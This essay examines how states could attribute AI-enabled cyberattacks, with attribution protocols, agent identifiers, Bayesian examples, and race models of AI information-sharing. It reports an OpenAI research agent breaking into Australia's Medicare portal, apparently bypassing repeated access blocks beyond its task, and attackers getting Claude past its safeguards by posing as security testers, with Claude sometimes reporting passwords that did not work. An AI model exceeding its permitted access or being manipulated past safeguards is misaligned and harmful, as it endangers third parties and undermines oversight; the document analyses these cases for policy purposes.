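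Investigators would need to know how much the people involved had decided before the agent took over. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) raises this problem in the related law on when civilians who help in a war lose their protection from attack. Under ICRC guidance, a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities by causing harm in one step, or by playing an integral part in a concrete, coordinated operation that causes it. A volunteer who has a language model draft an attack program and then launches it meets this test, as does one who approves each step an agent proposes. But someone who sets a broad goal and leaves the system to find targets does not seem to meet it, which would put them in the same legal category as a weapons researcher.

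They want to measure how specific the goal was at launch, but find that existing technical instruments for AI governance do not record this. Such a record could also help with Article 8 by showing whether the gang had passed on an instruction to attack hospitals or came up with the plan itself. The gang is unlikely to volunteer its logs, but the company that runs the model may have them, and could also notice if someone in Belmark's government was paying the gang's bill.

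### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives an example of what an AI developer can see when its product is used in an attack. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The operators got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins, banned the accounts, and notified victims and the authorities.

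Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, at times carrying out several operations a second. Its human operators chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to break-in, and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while its operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. The operators had to check its results because it sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work. Their approvals readily establish that the operators, whoever they were, meant to break in. The share of the work that software did does not affect whether a state was responsible.

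The attackers' identity is harder to judge. Anthropic blames a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, and SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that it does so with "high confidence". But Anthropic's published account gives no reasons for naming China and no technical details that other investigators could compare with their own. The code would not have helped much, since the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that anyone can download. Anthropic may have good evidence in its account records, and publishing it could teach attackers what to hide. Outsiders therefore have to trust a company with a commercial interest in appearing vigilant.

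"State-sponsored" is not a legal category. Article 4 would apply if the operators were Chinese intelligence officers, and Article 8 would apply if they were contractors following orders. If they were a private group that received government money but chose its own targets, their work might not be attributable to China under the Nicaragua judgment. Even clear attribution would not necessarily prove a breach, because international law has no general ban on espionage. Some governments argue, however, that particular intrusions violate sovereignty.

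Anthropic, a private company, made the public accusation. A government might have kept quiet to protect its sources or avoid disrupting an upcoming summit, but Anthropic did not have to weigh those interests in the same way. Companies that can observe an attack through their own systems may increasingly decide when the public learns of it and whom the public blames.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Investigators could have identified OpenAI from the company's own records, but nobody had ordered the break-in and no state was behind it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released by the Australian government, reports that it was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models. The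 agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it entered the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public files. The AI Incident Database adds that the agent had reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare. Staff noticed the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw in the portal on 15 September. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the effect on privacy "minor" and that the agent reached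 three other systems.

The machines were OpenAI's, and its staff had set the research task, but as far as the public record shows, no one told the agent to break in. OpenAI is a private company and was not acting for the US government, so none of the articles makes the United States responsible. Contracts with the Pentagon do not make a company an organ of the state. The case therefore falls under Australian law, where intent is also a problem. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI will face no criminal penalties, and that the government is considering a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by models they developed. Prosecutors could prove such an offence by showing what the company had failed to do, without having to establish the agent's intent.

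The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* finds that the government had designed its procedures for malicious cyber activity, not for a breach like this one. Officials were unsure how novel the breach was and were slow to consider its wider implications. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email reached Services Australia.

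Australia learned that the agent was OpenAI's because OpenAI disclosed it. If officials had detected the intrusion in June without that explanation, they would have seen an unknown program trying to get non-public data from one government health system after another, and could reasonably have suspected foreign espionage first. Because Australia and the United States are allies, a phone call to OpenAI would probably have resolved the question. If a Chinese company's agent had entered a Pentagon network during a crisis over Taiwan, the company could have given an equally honest explanation, but American officials would have had little reason to believe it without seeing the logs.

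## Protocols for attributing cyberattacks between states

American officials would have more reason to believe a Chinese company's explanation of a break-in if the two governments had already agreed which logs to hand over and to whom. An attribution protocol settles such questions before either side knows whether it will be the victim or the suspect. It also gives investigators time to consider suspects other than the first plausible one.

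### How first suspicions mislead

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq over weapons inspections, intruders broke into unclassified computers at American military bases. Some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected that Iraq was trying to disrupt the deployment. The investigation, code-named Solar Sunrise, led instead to two teenagers in California and their mentor, an 18-year-old Israeli. Officials had linked the intrusions to Iraq because of the timing and the provider's location, although the intruders had not tried to frame Iraq.

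Some attackers use a false flag, planting evidence to make someone else look guilty. In April 2015 hackers took the French television network TV5Monde off the air for 18 hours and posted Islamic State propaganda on its social media accounts. According to *Stateless Attribution*, a RAND Corporation report (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), people immediately blamed a "Cyber Caliphate". By June the security company FireEye had traced the attack to APT28, a Russian hacking group, using the servers, malware and timestamps involved.

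The hackers who attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, planted a false flag in their code. During the opening ceremony, their malware disabled the Wi-Fi and the Games' website, so some visitors could not print their tickets. Parts of the program resembled North Korean malware, and other parts resembled Chinese tools. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then found that a piece of hidden data matching North Korean malware did not fit the program that contained it, so someone must have copied it in. In 2020 American prosecutors blamed Russian military intelligence and charged the same six officers as in the NotPetya case. Russia, whose team the organisers had barred over doping, denied involvement.

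These cases are famous because the early guess was wrong, so they don't show how often that happens. But Iraq, the Islamic State and North Korea were all enemies the victims already feared, and a government is less likely to keep investigating once the evidence points to an enemy.

### The steps, from evidence to publication

No treaty contains a complete protocol, but governments and researchers have proposed most of the parts. Ardania's blackout shows how they would fit together.

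Before the engineers wipe the infected control computers and restore the power, they should copy the disks and memory, save the network logs, and record who handles each copy. Otherwise, Belmark will say that Ardania altered the evidence. Hospitals can't wait for every machine to be copied, so the protocol should let engineers copy a few representative machines and repair the rest at once.

Ardania then notifies Belmark. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), which experts from 25 countries including the United States, China and Russia adopted by consensus, sets out norms under which a victim should notify the state from which the activity is coming. That state should acknowledge the notice, but doing so does not mean it accepts the contents. Because the notice is not an accusation, Ardania can send it on the first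 morning, long before it knows whether Belmark is responsible. The notice may prompt a guilty government to destroy records, so Ardania has reason to secure the evidence first and leave out details that Belmark doesn't need.

Ardania should then ask Belmark for specific help, such as preserving the records of one server and finding out who rented it. The UN experts suggested common templates for such requests, and for replies that say what help is possible and by when. Belmark's answer is weak evidence of whether it was responsible. A guilty government would probably refuse, but an innocent one might also refuse if the server held its own secrets.

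Investigators should state how confident they are in their findings, with separate figures for the machines, the people and the state behind the attack. States also need a common scale for these figures. American intelligence analysts use "likely" for a probability of 55–80%, while British analysts use it for 55–75%, and rivals would have much more room for misunderstanding than these two allies.

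Outside reviewers then examine copies of the evidence. Davis and colleagues propose that the accused should see the main findings before publication and have a fixed period to reply. Belmark could then point out, for example, that it had sold the server months earlier. Reviewers who disagree with the majority should be able to publish their reasons.

Publishing an accusation helps other countries fix the same weakness and may embarrass the attacker. But a private accusation strains relations less and lets the two sides argue over the evidence, as Kastelic (2022) points out in *Non-Escalatory Attribution of International Cyber Incidents*, a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute. Ardania could accuse Belmark privately first and publish only if Belmark refused to engage.

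Ardania also refrains from retaliating during this process. Kastelic recommends that states turn to sanctions or countermeasures only when dialogue has failed. Ardania could still expel the intruders from its own networks and would keep its right of self-defence against an armed attack. The pause needs a deadline, perhaps 30 days, or Belmark could delay Ardania's response indefinitely by asking for more documents.

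Governments have accepted such a pause before. *An International Attribution Mechanism for Hostile Cyber Operations* (Shany and Schmitt, 2020) traces the idea to the Hague peace conference of 1899, where the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens introduced voluntary commissions of inquiry to establish facts and gain time. Five years later, a Russian fleet on its way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, apparently mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. Some British newspapers called for war. The two governments put the case to five admirals from different countries, who found that no torpedo boats had been there, and Russia paid compensation. However, the inquiry had an easier task than Ardania's investigators because everyone knew whose navy had fired.

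### How much a clue is worth

Outside reviewers should ask how likely each clue would be if someone else had carried out the attack. Suppose Ardania has narrowed the suspects to Belmark and a third country imitating Belmark. Based on motives and past behaviour, its analysts consider Belmark three times as likely to be responsible, a probability of 75%. Engineers then find tools that Belmark's hackers have used before.

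The analysts estimate that such tools would appear with probability 0.8 if Belmark attacked, since it might have switched to new ones. If the third country attacked, the probability would be only 0.2, because a convincing imitation takes skill. By Bayes' rule, they multiply the earlier odds by the ratio of the two probabilities:

3 × (0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 12

The odds are now 12 to 1 that Belmark was responsible, or about 92%.

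Now suppose that AI makes imitation easy and raises the 0.2 to 0.6. The same tools on the same computers now give

3 × (0.8 ÷ 0.6) = 4

or odds of 4 to 1, which is 80%. The chance of blaming the wrong country has risen from one in 13 to one in five. If Ardania's law required 90% confidence before a countermeasure, the evidence would have been good enough before AI but would not be now.

The result also depends on what the analysts believed before they found the tools:

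| Odds of Belmark before the tools | Result if imitation is hard (0.2) | Result if imitation is easy (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 (75%) | 92% | 80% |
| 1 to 1 (50%) | 80% | 57% |
| 1 to 3 (25%) | 57% | 31% |

When an attacker's tools are easy to imitate, finding them only slightly changes analysts' initial judgement of who was responsible. The attribution then rests largely on whom they already suspected, which is how officials came to suspect Iraq in 1998.

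More clues of the same kind may not help. If the code also contains comments in Belmark's language, anyone who had copied Belmark's tools would probably have copied the comments too, so they add almost nothing and the odds stay near 12 to 1. An analyst who treated the comments as independent evidence might multiply the odds by another four and report 48 to 1, or 98%.

All these numbers are invented, and nobody has a reliable figure for how often attackers imitate one another. The example also leaves out the possibility that a gang acted on its own. It is useful because it makes analysts write down their assumptions, so a reviewer can challenge the 0.2 and not just the word "likely".

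### What the United Nations offers

The UN experts' 2021 report covers several steps of the protocol, but its norms are voluntary. It says that accusations against states "should be substantiated", and that tracing an attack to a country's territory may not be enough to blame its government. Neither statement specifies how much evidence an accuser must show, or to whom. CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms* says that all UN members endorsed the norms in 2021, but concludes that agreement on norms has not been enough by itself. Shany and Schmitt found that governments rarely release the evidence behind their accusations.

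Since 2024, a UN directory of points of contact has helped states notify each other of serious cyber incidents. More than 100 states have named diplomatic and technical officials whom other governments can reach. The directory does not collect evidence. Technicians in one state can use it to find whom to contact in another at any hour, but that official may have no authority to preserve a server's records.

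The newest UN forum, the Global Mechanism, is a permanent body in which all member states discuss cyber security, but it has no investigators. In July 2025, after four years of talks, governments agreed to create it (Meyer, 2026, *Global Cyber Security*). It covers threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and help for countries with weaker defences, and will hold a review conference every five years (Digital Watch, *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*).

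The UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity held its first substantive session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, under Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary written partly with AI, records that delegates worried about AI speeding up attacks and about states using proxies to deny involvement. Russia pressed for legally binding agreements and a better contact directory, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity* reports that the European Union wanted states to start using the measures they already had. Both sides therefore have some interest in the directory, so early progress is most likely there.

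Progress on evidence will be harder. Some states objected to accrediting outside organisations, although companies and researchers hold much of the forensic expertise. Global Partners Digital (2026) warned before the session that treating consensus as unanimity could slow the Mechanism and weaken its decisions. Two working groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026, one on emerging threats to critical infrastructure and the other on helping states protect it. They could draft a standard notice for suspected AI incidents without deciding who investigates them.

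### Joint statements and proposed investigators

The most common form of international attribution is a joint statement by allies. Five countries joined the United States in blaming North Korea for the WannaCry attack of 2017, twelve governments coordinated their statements on NotPetya, and more than 20 countries blamed Russia for attacks on Georgia. Kastelic notes that some members of a coalition may be unable to check the evidence themselves, so an attribution by twelve governments may rest on one country's investigation, with the other eleven adding political weight but almost no proof.

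Three proposals would have created a separate investigator. *Confidence-Building Measures in Cyberspace*, a 2014 report by Healey, Mallery and colleagues for the Atlantic Council think tank, suggested that states set up a council to investigate attacks and settle the resulting disputes. The council would grow gradually out of joint investigations by groups of willing states, sometimes with help from companies. It could recommend ways to calm a dispute or refer the case to another body.

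In 2016, Microsoft proposed a body of government and private experts to attribute cyberattacks. It would work by consensus and publish only some of its findings. Lawfare's *Microsoft Proposes an Independent Body for Making Attribution Judgments* notes that the company's paper anticipated that governments might be reluctant to give such a body power. Microsoft's later proposal, *An attribution organization to strengthen trust online*, makes the body non-governmental and denies governments a veto over its reports. The body would take only major cases, such as attacks on power grids, and leave any punishment to states.

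Davis and colleagues, whose study Microsoft paid for, went further and excluded governments from membership. Their consortium would have 20 to 40 experts from companies, universities and research institutes. A victim would ask for an investigation and give the consortium access to its networks. The consortium would choose its cases much as the US Supreme Court does, with a minority of members able to accept one. Small teams would analyse the evidence independently before comparing results, and the consortium would publish its conclusion with a confidence level and any dissent.

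| Design | Who takes part | Evidence available | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN norms | All member states | None | Endorsed in 2021; voluntary |
| UN contact directory | Officials whom states name | Whatever states send each other | In use since 2024 |
| Global Mechanism | All member states | Whatever states present | First substantive session in July 2026 |
| Joint statements | Allies | What the leading accuser shares | In regular use |
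| Atlantic Council plan | States, sometimes with companies | Results of joint investigations | Not created |
| Microsoft plan | At first public and private experts; later mainly private ones | Data from companies and victims | Not created as proposed |
| RAND plan | Private experts only | Victims' networks and volunteered data | Not created |

Microsoft, Mastercard and the Hewlett Foundation set up the CyberPeace Institute in 2019. Shany and Schmitt regard it more as a source of information for investigators than as an attribution body, and found that the other plans had not gained much momentum by 2020. They concluded from workshops with officials and experts that states with strong cyber forces see little need for an international investigator, while countries with less technical capacity are more interested. Few states have taken an official position, but Japan has expressed reservations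 and Pakistan has favoured a common approach under the UN. In 2025, Jason Healey was still calling for a new way to keep the peace in cyberspace in *A Multistakeholder Model of Cyber Peace*, an article written with Guéhenno and Grinberg.

Leaving governments out would make the RAND consortium easier to start but less able to complete an attribution. It could examine the code from Ardania's grid and perhaps trace a gang's payments. It probably could not establish that a Belmark colonel had given the order, because the proof might be an intercepted call. Davis and colleagues accept this limit and propose that the consortium announce when a case needs government intelligence. The consortium would be most useful for catching errors like the forged Olympic data, a task that depends more on skilled analysts than on spies.

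The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) offers a more official model. In 2018 its members decided that its experts could help identify the perpetrators of a chemical attack if the state where it happened asked. But the OPCW already had a treaty and a technical staff, and cyber investigators have neither.

### Objections to a protocol

Intelligence services object that showing evidence can expose their sources. A protocol can reduce this risk by requiring only technical evidence and by letting reviewers see sensitive material in confidence. But the link between a gang and a government is the hardest part to prove and the most likely to depend on secrets. Ardania could still submit the code and logs, and mark the government link as a claim that outsiders have not checked.

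Distrust from China and Russia is harder to remedy. *Cyber Attrition* recounts that after China was suspected of the theft of US government personnel records in 2015, Beijing called the speculation neither "responsible nor scientific". A joint project of the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies found that differences between the United States and China over public attribution were increasingly harming their relations. China has also criticised the OPCW's investigations for lacking transparency, so making an attribution body international would not be enough to win its trust. Davis and colleagues named Kaspersky, Huawei and Microsoft as possible members of their consortium, but the United States has since banned sales of Kaspersky's software, so a panel with all three would be difficult to assemble today.

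Rivals could instead agree on reviewers in peacetime. Ardania and Belmark might each list 20 laboratories in other countries, strike out any they distrust, and keep the rest. If none were left, they would at least learn this before a crisis.

A review can also be useful when the accused rejects it. International investigators blamed North Korea for sinking the South Korean warship Cheonan in 2010, and Russian units for shooting down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014. The University of Washington (2017) studied both investigations as possible models for cyber attribution. Davis and colleagues think the published technical evidence made the findings widely credible despite the denials. That is fair for Flight 17 but too strong for the Cheonan, since the UN Security Council condemned the attack without blaming North Korea. Even so, Ardania may care more about persuading its neighbours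 to support sanctions than about getting Belmark to confess.

Attribution can also take months. FireEye needed about two months to identify the likely attackers of TV5Monde, and the United States took seven months to blame North Korea publicly for WannaCry. Ministers facing an angry public may not wait that long, and a punishment that arrives months later may deter less. But engineers can restore power and block the intruders without knowing who they are, so the delay affects only retaliation. Interim findings after a few days would help, provided they included confidence figures.

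Some governments would rather keep attribution ambiguous. Shany and Schmitt mention that victims may fear embarrassment, or public pressure to respond once they name a culprit. A leader who privately knows that Belmark caused the blackout can settle the matter in a phone call, but one who has just published a 60-page report may feel obliged to retaliate. This is a good objection to compulsory publication, including the RAND plan's proposal that the consortium publish every finding. It is a much weaker objection to preserving evidence, notifying the suspected state and holding back retaliation, because all of these can be done in secret.

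Governments also value ambiguity because they carry out cyber operations themselves. A state with a strong cyber force gives up some freedom by agreeing to investigations, and may gain little if it can already identify its attackers. This may explain such states' lack of interest better than doubts about the methods do.

### Making AI agents traceable

Agents that carried identifiers would give investigators a clue that an imitator could not easily copy. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed such identifiers in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), so that people dealing with an AI system could look up information about it. In one version, the company running an agent would attach a digitally signed number to the agent's traffic. A victim could send the number to the company, which would use it to find the customer's account and logs. The public would not see the customer's name.

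With an identifier of this kind, Services Australia might have learned in June, months earlier than it did, that the agent in its Medicare portal was OpenAI's. It could then have asked the company to stop the agent. But the agent was reportedly getting around access blocks, and a program that does so might also remove its identifier. Network equipment that the agent cannot control would therefore have to add the identifier.

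In the earlier example, easy imitation left the odds at 4 to 1 that Belmark was responsible. Suppose a company's records now link the agent to an account that Belmark's cyber command has used before. If such records would appear with probability 0.5 when Belmark attacked and 0.05 when the third country did, the odds rise to 40 to 1, a probability of about 98%. The 0.05 allows for the possibility that the third country stole the account. If stealing accounts became as easy as copying code, this clue would lose its value too.

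Serious attackers, including militaries, will avoid identifiers whenever they can, by running an open model on their own computers or removing the label. Identifiers would mainly help investigators identify accidents, commercial agents that exceed their instructions, and criminals who rent a model from a large company. This would still be useful in a crisis, because investigators could quickly rule out some innocent explanations and concentrate on the rest. Identifiers would also reduce privacy, since companies would have to keep records of what customers' agents did, and a government could demand those records for purposes unrelated to cyberattacks.

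A company's home government may also object. If an American firm's agent broke into a Chinese power station, the US government might forbid the firm to send its logs to the Chinese government. The protocol could have the firm give the logs to the agreed reviewers instead, with customers' names and trade secrets removed.

A state could keep its military agents' logs secret but deposit a digital fingerprint of them with a neutral party at regular intervals. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and it does not reveal the contents. If Belmark later wanted to prove that its agent had blacked out Ardania's capital against orders, it could release the logs, and the reviewers could check that nobody had rewritten them after the deposit. Belmark could still have falsified the logs from the start, but it would have had to do so before it knew it would need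 an excuse.

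## What rivals could tell each other about AI progress, and whether it would make them safer

On the Wednesday of the crisis between Ardania and Belmark, spies on each side warned that the other country was months away from an AI system that could disable their own country's air defences. Logs could settle what Belmark's agent did in Ardania's power grid, but they would not help with these reports. The two governments could have told each other how far their projects had got. That might have calmed them, but there are serious arguments that it could have made matters worse.

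### What there is to share

A state can tell its rival a good deal about AI without revealing how advanced its own systems are. The table lists types of information roughly from least to most sensitive.

| What a state shares | Fear it could calm | Advantage it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine (its rules for using military AI) | That machines may start or widen a war | Where its forces will hold back |
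| Incidents | That an accident was an attack | Which systems fail, and how |
| Safety methods | That the state will lose control of its own AI | Ways to make AI more useful as well as safer |
| Results of tests for dangerous capabilities | That it already has a decisive weapon | How close the race is, and what its AI cannot do |
| Computing power | That it is running a huge secret project | The size and location of its data centres |
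| Training plans | That a sudden leap is coming | When to hurry, or when to attack |
| The techniques themselves | That it will leave its rival hopelessly behind | The lead itself |

Rivals can begin sharing doctrine by agreeing on vocabulary. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes a glossary that American and Chinese experts are compiling, with "autonomous weapons" among the first terms they discussed. Agreeing on a definition reveals almost nothing sensitive, and it could stop an Ardanian analyst from misreading a Belmark manual.

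Safety methods are harder to place. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, a guide to unofficial talks between experts, give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce more of the kind they prefer. This makes a model less likely to do harm, but it also makes it a better tool, including for an army. Other safety methods have no such side effect. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of its permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

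### The case for sharing

A government that knows little about a rival's progress tends to plan for the worst. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. When the United States discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, but it went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, suggest that credible information about the Soviet programme might have prevented this race. They also recall that Albert Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to look into atomic weapons, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known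 that Germany would fail to build one.

Better information could also remove a reason to strike first. If Ardania's generals think Belmark will have a decisive weapon in six months, they may want to attack while they still can. Belmark then has good reason to prove that the weapon is five years away, if that is true. But if it is only four months away, an honest answer would add to the pressure to attack soon. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Bas and Coe in which preventive war depends more on how soon a state is likely to finish a weapon than on whether it is building one.

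The missile race illustrates two other limits. Information helps only if the rival can trust it, and what Khrushchev told the Americans about his missiles was false. The truth was also dangerous for him, because it would have shown Washington that it had ten times as many missiles as he did.

Knowing a rival's capability also doesn't reveal its intentions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that may soon gain a decisive advantage through AI. Only that state knows whether it would use the advantage to violate its rival's sovereignty. If Belmark were in this position and published every test result it had, Ardania would still not know whether Belmark would violate its sovereignty.

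### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the best-known theoretical argument against sharing. It models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the winner builds anything.

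A team values a disaster at 0, its own safe success at 1, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is tiny, a mediocre team can overtake a highly skilled one just by dropping its precautions, but when µ is large it rarely can.

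Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose Ardania and Belmark are the only teams, *e* is 1 and µ is 2. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

If neither state knows its own capability or its rival's, both take every precaution. Cutting safety from 1 to 0.9 would raise Ardania's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%, but one win in ten would end in disaster. Its chance of a safe win would fall from 50% to about 49%, so it has no reason to do so.

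If each side knows only its own capability, each sets its safety at half that level. When Belmark does this, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so Ardania, with capability *c* and safety *s*, wins with probability *c* − *s*. Ardania's chance of a safe win is *s*(*c* − *s*), which is highest when *s* is half of *c*. With a capability of 1.5, Ardania chooses a safety of 0.75 and accepts a 25% risk of disaster if it wins.

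If each knows both capabilities, the risk depends on the gap between them. Suppose Ardania's capability is 1.5 and Belmark's is 1.2. Belmark could score 1.2 by dropping all its precautions, so Ardania can stay ahead only by lowering its safety level to 0.3, which means a 70% risk of disaster. If Belmark's capability were only 0.3, Ardania could take every precaution, score 0.5 and still be ahead.

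| What the teams know | Disaster risk at 1.5 against 1.2 | Disaster risk at 1.5 against 0.3 | Average over all races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Both | 70% | 0% | 42% |

Full knowledge of each other's progress makes a lopsided race safer and a close one much more dangerous. With these numbers, the gap between rivals is wide enough for complete safety in only a quarter of races, and the close races raise the average risk from 33% to 42%.

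The ranking of secrecy and openness can change with the assumptions. Raising µ to 4, so that skill matters more, cuts the average risk to 8% when teams know only their own capability and to 23% when they also know their rival's, so secrecy still looks better. But in a less hostile race where risk-taking counts for more (*e* = 0.5, µ = 1), the risk is 56% under secrecy and 42% under openness. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this exception, though their abstract says without qualification that information increases the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states deciding whether to race or pause, also warns about knowing too much of a rival's progress.

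The safest row of the table, where teams don't know their own capability, is no longer an option. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues could argue that AI teams were effectively in that position because nobody knew how hard the problem was, but developers now test their models constantly. The practical choice is between the other two rows, where the difference in safety is smaller and either row can be the safer one.

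### What changes when luck matters

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, even if the lead is tiny. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of their set-up but let luck play a part. The chance that a team wins depends on its lead in the score:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

The number *m* is called decisiveness. A team with a lead of 0.3 wins 57% of the time if *m* is 1, 86% if *m* is 6 and almost always if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model.

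In the main simulation, with high enmity (0.9) and a µ of 1.44, openness is more dangerous than secrecy when *m* is above 6 and safer when it is below. This is because, under openness, teams that know the race is close cut precautions for a small lead, but quickly become more careful once luck makes that lead worth less. Under secrecy, much of the danger comes from weak teams that gamble because they expect to be behind, and these teams are slower to become careful as luck matters more.

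So the two models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about whether a small lead decides the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a small lead to matter little early in a technology's development (low *m*), when nobody knows which approach will work, and to matter much more near the end (high *m*). In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well when they would have a bomb, and they were working hastily and in secret. On this view, rivals should share their progress early and stop sharing it when the technology is nearly complete.

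It is hard to say where AI is on that path. Emery-Xu and colleagues cited a survey in which experts gave an even chance of AI outperforming people at every job by 2060, and warned against hype. AI has since advanced much faster than such forecasts implied, which suggests a later stage and a higher *m*. But several companies in two countries keep overtaking one another, so a small lead has not yet been decisive. Even if *m* is low, a government that believes the next model will be decisive will act as if *m* were high.

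Their historical cases are weaker than their mathematics. They present the space race as a close contest that became riskier once the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed where each side stood. The United States did hurry, and launched its own satellite four months later, but a failed rocket posed no danger to the rest of the world. Their example of secrecy keeping a close contest calm is South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race, but its nuclear programme was hardly close to either superpower's.

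A wide gap may also be less safe than both models imply. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races, finds that a laggard waits until it catches up before using a risky technology, provided that it is weak or the rivalry is moderate. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work in which a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high. A state that hates its rival and learns that it is losing may take the risk of using an unsafe system.

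Both main models also leave out much that matters to generals. In them, a "disaster" is an accident with the new technology, and states cannot attack each other. States receive true information and cannot bluff. In the basic versions, only one side ever uses the technology, whereas rival armies will both use AI. When Emery-Xu and colleagues made the risk of disaster depend on the loser's precautions too, the risk rose, because each side kept less of the benefit of its own caution. Guest and Williams add that real developers are not single minds maximising expected value. They conclude that the effect of disclosure on racing is unclear, and that national security is a stronger reason for keeping capabilities secret.

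### When proof exposes a weakness

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that national security hinders arms control even when both sides want an agreement, because inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. Arms races are expensive, and enough inspectors could catch almost any cheating, so fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why rivals so seldom agree on limits.

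A deal works only if inspections reveal enough to catch violations but not so much that the inspecting side is tempted to attack. Suppose Ardania would trust a limit on Belmark's AI only if inspections had at least a 60% chance of catching a breach. Belmark calculates that any inspection with more than a 40% chance would also reveal how it guards its bases, and that Ardania would then gain more from attacking than from keeping the deal, so no inspection would satisfy both states. If a better inspection method let Belmark accept a 70% chance of detection, both could agree to any level from 60% to 70%. In one formal model of this problem, a deal is always possible if inspections reveal nothing else of military use, however tempting it is to cheat.

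Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and he lived in the palaces large enough to conceal such work. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was backing attempts to overthrow him. He therefore had good reason to keep inspectors from learning where he slept, even though he had no weapons to hide. Many historians have thought he obstructed inspectors so that Iran would believe he was still armed, but Coe and Vaynman rely on research by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for this in the Iraqi records.

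Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They reached no agreement on aircraft or armies, because such limits would have required inspections. Britain's Admiralty feared that inspectors would find its stocks at "a dangerously low level", which would have revealed the shortage to Britain's enemies and alarmed its ally France.

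The 1987 Soviet–American treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can ease the trade-off. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The two sides agreed to more limited access. At one Soviet factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

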